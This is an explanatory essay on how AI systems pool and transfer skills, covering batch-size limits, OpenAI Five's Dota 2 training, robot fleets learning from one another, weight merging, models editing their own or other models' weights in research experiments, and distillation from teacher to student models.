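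The 2018 relation can also fail. It predicts that a larger batch always needs more data to reach the same error. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) examined a schedule, now common among large developers, that holds the step size constant for most of the training. The curves for different batch sizes crossed, so the batch size that needed the least data depended on the target error. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimiser of that name needs 10–15% fewer tokens than the usual one, and that this advantage persists at large batch sizes. The formula is best treated as a rough guide to where returns diminish. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes the critical batch as the point where doubling the batch stops halving the steps, but notes that a precise definition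 is hard to give.

None of these revisions removes the limit, though longer training runs raise it somewhat. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes an earlier fit in which the critical batch is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. For a run of a trillion tokens, the critical batch is about 10 million. A run with 100 times as much data has a critical batch only about nine times as large, so it needs more than 11 times as many steps, however many copies are used. The fit comes from a model with 302 million weights, so applying it to the largest models is a guess.

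Training steps take time because they have to happen in order. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) assumes 20 training tokens per weight, or 20 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion weights. At 17 million tokens a step, that is about 1.2 million steps, or 69 days if each takes five seconds. Adding data-parallel copies does not make individual steps faster. How much the need to run steps in order limits future models depends mainly on how much larger batches can become.

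### 45,000 years of Dota 2

OpenAI Five, which the company OpenAI trained from 2018 to 2019, shows what pooling experience can do when that experience is easy to generate. It played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls one hero. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and much of the map is hidden from each team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with 159 million weights. Copies of this network controlled all five heroes. Many machines ran games between copies and sent the records to a pool of up to 1,536 graphics processors, which computed gradients from different parts of the records, averaged them and updated the weights. After every 32 updates, the processors published a new version for the playing machines to copy.

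In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The games used only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules handled some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items. Berner and colleagues also noticed a few differences from human play, such as moving heroes between parts of the map more often, which is at least modest evidence that the system found new strategies as well as learning old ones faster.

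In 2018, OpenAI's Dota 2 system played about 180 years' worth of games every day, or 900 years counting the five heroes separately (The Register, *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, 2018). OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years over ten months, an average of 250 years a day. That daily average equals about 91,000 games running at once, day and night, at normal speed.

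OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman compared this with the practice that a human professional needs. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk Trained For Thousands* gives his figure as at least 12,000 hours, and PCGamesInsider.biz as up to 20,000. The system's 45,000 years come to about 394 million hours, or 20,000 to 33,000 times as much. At eight hours a day, however, a person would need four to seven years to put in the practice, and the machines took ten months. Pooling more than made up for slow learning in calendar time, by a factor of five to eight, but only because the game could run on thousands of computers at once. (People also begin with years of experience of the world and of other games, while this network began with random weights.)

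Part of the difference came from changes during the project, as the game's publisher updated the rules and OpenAI's engineers altered the network. The engineers transferred the old weights into the altered network more than twenty times, preserving as much of its skill as possible. They estimated that restarting after each major change would have taken 40 months instead of ten. But when they trained a fresh network on the final version of the game, it took two months and about a fifth of the original computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the older network. The inherited weights seem to have limited the older network's skill. If the amount of play fell in proportion to the computation, the fresh network still needed some 4,000 to 7,000 times as much practice as a professional.

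The project also tested how much adding copies sped up training. Early on, training with a batch eight times as large, and eight times as many machines to supply and process it, reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast. Under the 2018 relation, this speedup would imply a critical batch of around 270,000 time steps, far below the 10 million or more that McCandlish and colleagues give for the same game. The relation may not fit, but there are other explanations for the gap. Berner and colleagues did not adjust the step size for each batch size, and they expected larger batches to help more as play improved.

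Fresh experience was also important. At first, the playing machines sent data only after finishing a whole game, by which time the weights had changed thousands of times. Gradients from such old games were often useless or even harmful. Data just eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes, slowed learning significantly, and using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. So the engineers had each machine send its data and fetch new weights about once a minute. This kind of pooling depends on getting experience to the central learner quickly and returning the improved weights before the old ones produce much more data.

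### Robots that pool their attempts

A robot cannot speed up its practice in this way. A fleet of 96 robots working day and night would take about 470 years to gather as much experience as OpenAI Five had. The experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a fleet of that size and avoided the problem by starting from a model that could already do much of the work.

The robots had two arms and used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers first trained it on human demonstrations and on corrections from people who took control when a robot went wrong. The robots then practised on their own, while people only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. When a robot failed, a program took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched the fleet's successful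 ones, including those by other robots, for similar moments. It then trained the shared model more often on what the successful robots had done next, and sent the new weights back to the fleet.

One task was packing a phone, which took two to three minutes and involved placing five items in a box and closing it. After training with 96 robots, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this over 120 attempts on two robots of the same model that had supplied none of the training data, so the skill carried over to other machines. Across five tasks, each using its largest fleet, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. People operating the robots by remote control did worse on every task, with a 75.0% success rate on phone packing. They would presumably do much better with their own hands, so we can't infer much from this about how the robots compare with a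 skilled packer.

More robots generally helped. On phone packing, the model reached 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had six times as much data. Because the fleet's size and the variety among its robots both grew along with the data, this comparison can't separate their effects. Soltoggio and colleagues propose measuring a group's advantage either by how well the learners do in a fixed time, as here, or by how long they take to reach a fixed level, as in the Dota batch test.

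Pooling did not always help. With eight robots, the model finished worse than it started on both phone packing and stool assembly, perhaps because such a small fleet had too few successes to match its failures. The method mattered too. After a single round of training with another method on pooled data, including human corrections, the model reached only 75.0% on phone packing, below the starting level of 79.2%.

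## Merging separately trained models and editing weights directly

Copies that train together, as in DiLoCo or the robot fleet, exchange updates often enough to stay similar. Merging is a harder test of pooling, because the models train separately and a program combines their weights only once, after training. If merging worked perfectly, one team could train a model to write code, another could train one to solve chemistry problems, and anyone with both sets of weights could make a model with both skills in the time it takes to add two lists of numbers.

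### Adding what each model learned

The usual method starts from a base model, a network that has already had its general training, and trains one copy of it further for each skill. Engineers call this further training fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy leaves a list of changes, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls a task vector. A program can then add several task vectors to the base:

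merged = base + Σ λᵢ × (modelᵢ − base)

Here λᵢ sets how strongly to apply the changes from model i. With one model and λ = 1, the formula gives that model back. The table shows a made-up base model with four weights and the changes that two fine-tuned copies learned.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Change for skill A | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
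| Change for skill B | +0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Merged, both λ = 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Merged, both λ = ½ | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Merged with TIES | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Both skills raise weight 1, so merging with λ at 1 raises it by more than either skill does alone. Only skill A changes weight 2, so a λ of 1 keeps the full change and a λ of ½ halves it. The skills conflict on weight 4, which is 1.3 in the copy with skill A and 0.5 in the copy with skill B. Adding both changes gives 1.0, which may suit neither skill. No λ is right for every weight, so engineers usually try several values on test problems.

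TIES, which Prateek Yadav and his colleagues published in 2023, first drops the smallest changes from each task vector (here, skill A's +0.1 on weight 3), on the assumption that they hardly matter. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. Weight 4 gets skill A's full +0.5, and TIES discards skill B's change to it. So TIES reduces interference partly by losing one skill's change wherever two conflict. DARE, a method from 2024, instead deletes a random share of the changes in each task vector and enlarges the rest, so that fewer changes conflict.

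It is somewhat surprising that such crude arithmetic works, because a network's layers do much more than add. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers an explanation. When two models come from the same base, adding their weights produces a network whose internal signals are close to the sum of the signals in the two separate models.

Task vectors can also produce a skill for which nobody had suitable training data. In one task arithmetic experiment, researchers wanted a model to tell favourable Yelp reviews from unfavourable ones without using labelled Yelp reviews. They took the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, added the weight changes from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted those from training on unlabelled Amazon text. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) describes the general pattern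 as an analogy, in which the new task relates to one known task as a second known task relates to a third. This is a modest example of combining models to get a skill that none of them had learned, although a person had to notice the analogy first.

### Why the models need a common starting point

The formula matches weights by their position in the file, so the models must have the same shape. The weight at each position must also serve the same function in both models, which is much less likely when the models started from different random weights.

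Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both give the same answers. For example, a tiny network can compute the absolute value of a number with two units (a unit is one of the sums that a layer computes). The first unit passes on positive inputs, the second passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed, and the output adds the two. Their input weights are 1 and −1. A second network that learned the same units in the opposite order has input weights of −1 and 1 and gives the same answers. Averaging the two networks gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs zero. The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways.

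Researchers test whether two networks are compatible by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring the error along the way. If the error stays low throughout, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and their average, the midpoint of the line, works too. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and his colleagues split image networks into two copies at different points in training, then trained each copy on the same data in a different order. The error between the copies usually rose steeply if they were split at the very start, but stayed low if they were split a little later, still early in training. Fine-tuned copies of one base model separate long after that point, which helps explain why task vectors from the same base can usually be added.

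In the 2022 paper *Git Re-Basin*, Samuel Ainsworth and his colleagues tried to merge independently trained networks with the same architecture. Their method matches the units in the second network to the most similar units in the first, reorders them to line up, and then averages the two networks. In the example above, it would swap the second network's two units, and the average would be perfect. On a standard set of small photographs, the method removed the rise in error caused by averaging two independently trained image networks, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. Reordering can't help where one network has learned a feature with no counterpart in the other. Most merging of language models therefore combines models descended from the same base model.

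### More skills and larger models

The largest measurement of how merging scales comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They took base models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights and fine-tuned nine copies of each, which they called experts, on five branches of mathematics, three sciences and computer code. They then merged the experts in different combinations, 10,866 in all, and measured how well each merged model predicted new text from these fields. The average error followed a simple rule:

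error = floor + A ÷ (k + b)

Here k is the number of experts merged, A depends on the size of the model and b is a small correction. If we ignore b, merging five experts removes 80% of the gap between an average single expert and the floor, and merging all nine removes 89%. Most of the benefit came from about the first five or six experts. Larger models had lower floors and generally needed fewer experts to get close to them.

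The reason is much the same as for averaging gradients. Each task vector combines a change that all the experts share with one specific to that expert. Averaging k of them keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest, so the merged model approaches the average expert. This reduces noise, but it limits pooling because it also shrinks the changes behind any skill that only one expert has. With nine experts at equal strength and the usual scaling, the merged model applies each expert's changes at one ninth of their original size.

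Wang and colleagues' averaging also makes merging look better than it would to somebody who already has the right expert. For each number of experts k, they averaged the results over every combination, or over a random sample of combinations for the largest models. A single expert tested on algebra was therefore usually an expert in something else, and adding more experts raised the chance of including the algebra one. We can't tell from the falling error whether a merged model matches the algebra expert at algebra. A lower error in predicting text also may not bring a proportional rise in problems solved.

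Wang and colleagues found that merging came close to training one model on all the fields together, and required negligible computing once the experts existed. The choice of method also mattered less as models grew. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) had reported the same for models with 64 billion weights, where plain averaging did about as well as TIES. The paper suggests that large models have more weights than fine-tuning on a small dataset can use, so there is less interference to resolve.

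*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* reports that merged models sometimes outperform the specialized models they were made from, but they usually don't. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) still treats matching the individual specialized models as an ideal and says that current methods of combining task vectors fall short of their potential.

### Sharing modules instead of averaging weights

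A group of learners can avoid interference by keeping each skill in separate weights. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) called their version of this SKILL in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*. Each of its 102 agents learned one image-classification task. All the agents used the same large, fixed network to turn a picture into a list of features. Each agent trained only a small module that turned those features into labels for its own task.

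Afterwards, each agent sent the others its module along with an "anchor", a short summary of its pictures in terms of the shared features. When an agent received a new picture, it compared it with all the anchors and used the module for the closest task. Every agent could then attempt all 102 tasks. Ge and colleagues reported that the group learned about 101.5 times as fast as one agent working through the tasks in turn.

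That is 99.5% of the maximum for 102 agents, whereas in the earlier example of gradient averaging, 10,000 copies learned only 100 times as fast as one. SKILL does so well because the agents never have to wait for one another. They share only at the end, and they share little data. But the total amount of training stays about the same, and the agents' skills are collected without being combined, so one agent's knowledge of flowers doesn't by itself make another better at recognising birds.

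Choosing a single module is enough for image classification because each picture belongs to one task and needs one label. But writing a program to analyse a chemistry experiment takes several skills at once, often within the same sentence. An agent that had to pick one module would lose the skills stored in the others, and combining the modules would bring back interference.

### Editing weights directly

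Merging requires a model that has already been trained in the skill. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a language model can instead work out useful changes to another model's weights by itself. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with about 800 million weights, better at mathematics. Astra could run Python code and test the small model on practice problems in up to 50 batches, but it could not compute gradients. It edited 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

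Astra's edit partly corrected a fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B rather than adding mathematical ability, which would have been a new way to pass on a skill without practice or training. The model tends to repeat itself until it runs out of room, as its own documentation warns. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers kept adding to the network's internal signals, and subtracted the pattern from part of each layer's output weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, reports that the share of answers running to the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93.0% to 33.1% after the edit.

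The small model could already do much of the mathematics without the edit. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) tested the original and edited models with "thinking" turned off, so that they answered without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. The unedited model scored 41.0% on MATH-500 and the edited one 37.2%, a difference that could be chance. Turning thinking off therefore recovered most of what the edit had achieved. With thinking on and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, Astra's edit raised the score from 15.6% to 24.0%, while an edit made with ordinary gradient descent raised it to 48.0%. Astra's edit works better with the longer limit that Takehi and colleagues used, but it was not clearly better than training at stopping the loops.

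A control experiment supports the same conclusion. Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the study, Gemma's MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The report says the researchers concluded that editing can remove obstacles to abilities a model already has, but cannot necessarily create missing ones.

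Kundu repeated the Qwen experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and got an even larger gain from quite different changes.

| Test | Before and after Astra's edit | Before and after Claude's edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% → 48.1% | 6.7% → 58.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% → 67.1% | 11.6% → 68.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% → 62.3% | 22.2% → 54.2% |

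Claude changed the output instead of the two layers. It made the choice of each next token more random and adjusted how likely the model was to write "Wait" or to end its reasoning. The added randomness accounted for about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. Claude's edits didn't help Gemma either. The two kinds of edit were very different but had similar effects, as we would expect if the aim was to break a loop, since there are many ways to do that.

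In *Self-WSP* (2026), changing 16 numbers raised a small model's MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 24.2%. Even at 32 bits each, those numbers come to 512 bits, or about five spoken sentences by Hinton's estimate. That is too little information to teach much mathematics, but it could be enough to stop an already capable model from repeating itself.

Critics have also questioned how remarkable the editing was. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, cites Matthew Honnibal, who called the study misleading because it mixed reading raw weights with running code on them, and Sean Goedecke, who argued that Astra had followed the steps a human researcher would take. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports a similar comment from Fazl Barez of Oxford, who told a reporter that Astra could probably do this only because it had been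 trained on people's earlier experiments. Even so, a repair that any competent researcher could make is useful if a machine can make it cheaply, and every copy of the repaired file includes it.

Other experiments in the same studies come closer to transferring a skill. Astra wrote the weights of small game-playing networks from the games' rules and source code. Its network for a simplified version of Breakout scored 517.4, against 15.8 for a network trained for 100 million steps. Claude wrote networks for several simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. It also made a single edit to a network that had always failed to drive a car up a hill, and the edited network succeeded in every attempt. But Kundu found that every control network followed a textbook method. Claude had started with a rule that people can state in words and translated it into weights. Nobody could write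 a tacit skill into weights this way, though copying and merging can still pass one on.

### A model that edits itself

The editor in these cases was far larger than the model it edited. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights. In each session, the model could run code, look at its answers to practice problems and test an edit by answering the same problems with and without it, but the researchers blocked the use of gradients. At the end, the model could submit the edit or withdraw it.

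In one set of eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it to 61.3%. In an earlier session without an outside check, the edit raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

Here too the gain came with fewer unfinished answers. At the start of the earlier session, 80.5% of the model's answers hit the length limit before finishing, but 96% of those it finished were right. On one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. That setting helps determine how quickly information about earlier text fades in the layer, so the change may have made it harder for the model to keep repeating the same sentence.

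Fan and colleagues also tested repair separately. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with large random numbers, after which the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, along with some in 19 others. This raised the copy's score to 33.0% on problems where the original scored 58.5%. Applying only the change to the damaged matrix raised it to 55.0%. The original values in the eight rows were lost, and the new ones were unrelated to them. The copy recovered because its skill was stored almost entirely elsewhere and the large random values had been interfering with it.

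Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits, and the models with 4 billion and 9 billion made random changes that ruined them. If this pattern continues, models larger than these may find faults that the largest of the four missed, but four models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the 6.6-point gain came from one successful attempt and did not build on the earlier 4.0-point gain, although Fan and colleagues stress that the model in use only got better over the sessions. *Self-WSP* did let some runs continue from an already edited model, and in these the best MATH-500 score rose from 24.7% to 32.2%. This is at least a short ratchet, though it stopped well below the 49.5% that GPT-6's best edit reached in the same evaluation.

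## Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs

Merging requires the weights of every model involved and usually a common starting point, but distillation requires neither. A teacher model produces outputs, and a training program adjusts a student model until its outputs are similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, describes this as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a small one with little loss of performance.

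The two models can differ in size and internal design because the method compares only their outputs. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean suggested that researchers had been slow to explore the method because they equated a network's knowledge with its weights. They proposed thinking of knowledge instead as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which many different networks could learn.

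Distillation is the closest of the machine methods for transferring skills to human teaching. The student model has its own weights and must learn the skill through training, much as a trainee surgeon must learn a technique through practice. It is also the only way to pass on knowledge between what Hinton calls mortal learners, whose knowledge is tied to their particular hardware. Unlike a human teacher, however, a machine teacher can produce hundreds of thousands of worked answers and provide the exact probability it assigned to each alternative.

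### What the teacher's near-misses convey

An ordinary label for a photograph gives only the right answer, whereas a trained network gives a probability for every possible answer. Hinton and colleagues point out that even the tiny probabilities are informative. A network will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Such ratios contain much of what the network has learned about which things look alike.

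Probabilities this small have almost no effect on ordinary training, so distillation first makes them larger. A network gives each class i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value brings the probabilities closer together. The table shows made-up scores for one picture of a BMW.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
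|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's scores | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 4 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Student's scores | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 4 | 76.6% | 6.3% | 17.1% |

This student recognises the BMW but has the other two classes the wrong way round. Training on the label would hardly correct that, because at the normal temperature the student already gives the right answer a probability of 99.75%. Distillation instead measures how far the student's probabilities qᵢ are from the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

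D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. In the example it is only 0.0097 at a temperature of 1 but 0.108 at a temperature of 4, so the error over trucks and carrots counts for 11 times as much. The full loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = T² × D + λ × (−ln q_correct)

The second term rewards the right answer at the normal temperature, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results when its weight λ was fairly low. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. (They wrote the first term as a cross-entropy, which differs from D only by an amount that the student cannot change.)

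One test of distillation used images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, while a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The large network had trained on shifted copies of the images, and the smaller one seems to have benefited from this without seeing any shifted copies itself.

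In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then answered "3" far too rarely, but after they adjusted the one setting responsible, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the adjustment based on test performance, which slightly inflates the result. Even so, the student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to other digits being 3s.

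Distillation can also combine networks whose weights can't usefully be averaged. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognisers, each starting from different random weights. A single recogniser classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and averaging all ten recognisers' predictions raised this to 61.1%. A single student network trained on those averaged predictions reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain. However, all ten had learned from the same recordings, so the student did not combine lessons from different data.

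### Finished answers and graded attempts

The simplest way to distil a language model is to collect the teacher's finished answers and train the student to predict each token in them. This requires only text, so it works with any model that a developer can query. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token gives the student more information at each step, but *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the usual formula assumes both models divide text into the same set of tokens.

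A student that learns only from finished answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice ends up in. Song and Zheng cite a 2011 analysis in which the worst-case total error from such mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers. On average, it will produce about half a bad token in a 100-token answer and nearly 50 in a 1,000-token answer.

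On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers. The teacher reads each one and computes the probability that it would itself have given to every token the student chose. Each token then receives a score:

score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 90%, the score is +0.59, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 1% instead, the score is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. The negative of this score, averaged over the student's own choices, is called reverse KL because it is the same divergence as before with teacher and student swapped.

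Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but a pass-or-fail check gives one score for a whole answer, however long. Here the teacher scores every token, showing where the answer went wrong. Thinking Machines gives the example of a small model that treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The words that began the wrong line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final answer received none because it followed from the preceding reasoning.

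A low score steers the student away from a token without showing it what to write instead, and a token the student never tries gets no score. Developers therefore usually train the student on finished answers first. The teacher's scores can also be misleading when the student's answer has already gone badly wrong, because the teacher's training may have included little text like it.

Generating new attempts throughout training takes a lot of compute and may often be unnecessary. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that training on a stored collection of the student's attempts often works better than generating fresh ones. How closely the teacher and student agree at the start helps predict which approach will work better. In OpenAI Five, by contrast, using data even a few minutes old slowed learning. The difference may be that a teacher can still give useful advice on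 an old attempt.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The company then trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared using R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these smaller models included versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so the skill passed between models designed by different companies.

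DeepSeek also tried using reinforcement learning to train the same skill directly into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The table compares this model with the distilled student and the teacher, using results from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Test | Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning | Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
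| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on every test and closed 43% to 78% of the gap between the other model and R1. But the comparison leaves out the resources needed to create R1, which has 671 billion weights. Somebody still had to use reinforcement learning to discover the skill before a student model could learn it through distillation.

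*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the samples came to about 6.4 billion tokens. By the earlier arithmetic, training the student on them once would take one chip about 850 hours, whereas copying finished weights takes seconds.

Far fewer samples can be enough when the student already has most of the necessary abilities. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a Qwen model of the same size that learned from 920 of R1's solutions to old AIME problems. The model outperformed three others that different teams had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems.

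In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team more directly compared how much compute two training methods need. Both methods started from the same model, which had eight billion weights and had already learned from a teacher's finished answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | not given |
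| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. With 100 processors, the distillation would take 18 hours and the reinforcement learning about a week. As with R1, these figures exclude the time spent training the teacher.

The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, counting a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning left the student's result unchanged on both AIME tests, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on one and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other. Each test has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one problem and is very weak evidence for the claim.

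Thinking Machines achieved a similar result with a student of the same size. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimates that reaching 70% by training on more of a teacher's finished answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether the total includes the computing used to produce those answers. The company extrapolated this estimate from a trend, because nobody ran the longer training.

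More recent methods combine a teacher with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) raised the AIME 2024 score of a model with 1.7 billion weights from 10.0% to above 41% within 150 updates. Reinforcement learning alone reached about 25% in 150 updates and 35% in 240.

### Combining several teachers

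Distillation now also does some of what researchers had hoped merging would do, by combining the skills of several specialist models in one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then used on-policy distillation to train one student to match them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also learned from several specialists.

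Training one student model on the outputs of several expert teachers avoids shrinking each expert's weight changes by averaging them. A mathematics problem can go to the mathematics teacher, and training finds weights that suit all the skills together. But somebody has to decide which teacher to use for each task and how much influence it should have. Song and Zheng warn that a student does not automatically keep all of its teachers' strengths.

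DeepSeek's use of this method in a flagship model shows that pooling skills through distillation is practical at a large scale. But engineers had deliberately trained those skills in separate experts, so the result doesn't show whether the method could combine what thousands of instances learn while working for different users.

### Style without ability, and students that are too small

Early attempts to distil chatbots were less successful than they looked. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training answers did not cover well. The models had copied ChatGPT's confident style without acquiring much of its knowledge.

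By 2025, student models started from much stronger base models, and their training samples included long reasoning instead of mostly short answers. A student model practises a calculation by imitating each step, but it learns at most one fact by imitating a confident statement about a historical event. Developers could also discard wrong solutions when problems had checkable answers.

Gudibande's warning about coverage still holds, though. The Qwen3 report tested the 32-billion-weight student of R1 alongside QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size. The student scored 94.3% on MATH-500, close to QwQ-32B's 98.0%, but on a test of following instructions in several languages it scored only 31.3%, against 68.3% for QwQ-32B.

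A student can also be too small for its teacher. In 2025 Dan Busbridge and his colleagues trained many pairs of teachers and students and fitted a formula for the student's error. According to Song and Zheng, the formula uses the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's own error. For a given student and amount of training, a better teacher helps up to a point, after which improving the teacher further can make the student worse. Which teacher is best depends on how much the student trains as well as on its size.

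Busbridge and colleagues also asked when distillation is a better use of computing than ordinary training. If the teacher already exists, or will teach many students, distillation works better up to a certain amount of computing, which grows with the size of the student. If a developer must train a teacher for just one student, it is usually better to train the student directly. These results concern the early, general stage of training, so they don't show how best to teach a skill such as mathematical reasoning. They do suggest that distillation saves the most computing when many models can learn from one model's discovery.

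A stronger teacher is also of little use if it has nothing new to teach. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for on-policy distillation to work: the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities that the student did not encounter in training. A teacher with higher test scores does not necessarily have such abilities.

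### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student model can sometimes outperform a teacher of the same size, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes. One reason is that some of a teacher's mistakes are random. A 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems with one answer each, but 83.3% when researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Another student trained on such majority answers could learn to give them on the first attempt, and so outperform the model that wrote them.

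A checker can have the same effect as a vote among the teacher's answers. If a teacher solves a problem once in ten attempts and a program keeps only the correct solution, the student trains on much better work than the teacher usually produces. In terms of cumulative culture, the vote or checker selects what to keep, and distillation passes it on. But a vote won't remove a mistake the teacher makes consistently, and many useful kinds of work have no reliable checker.

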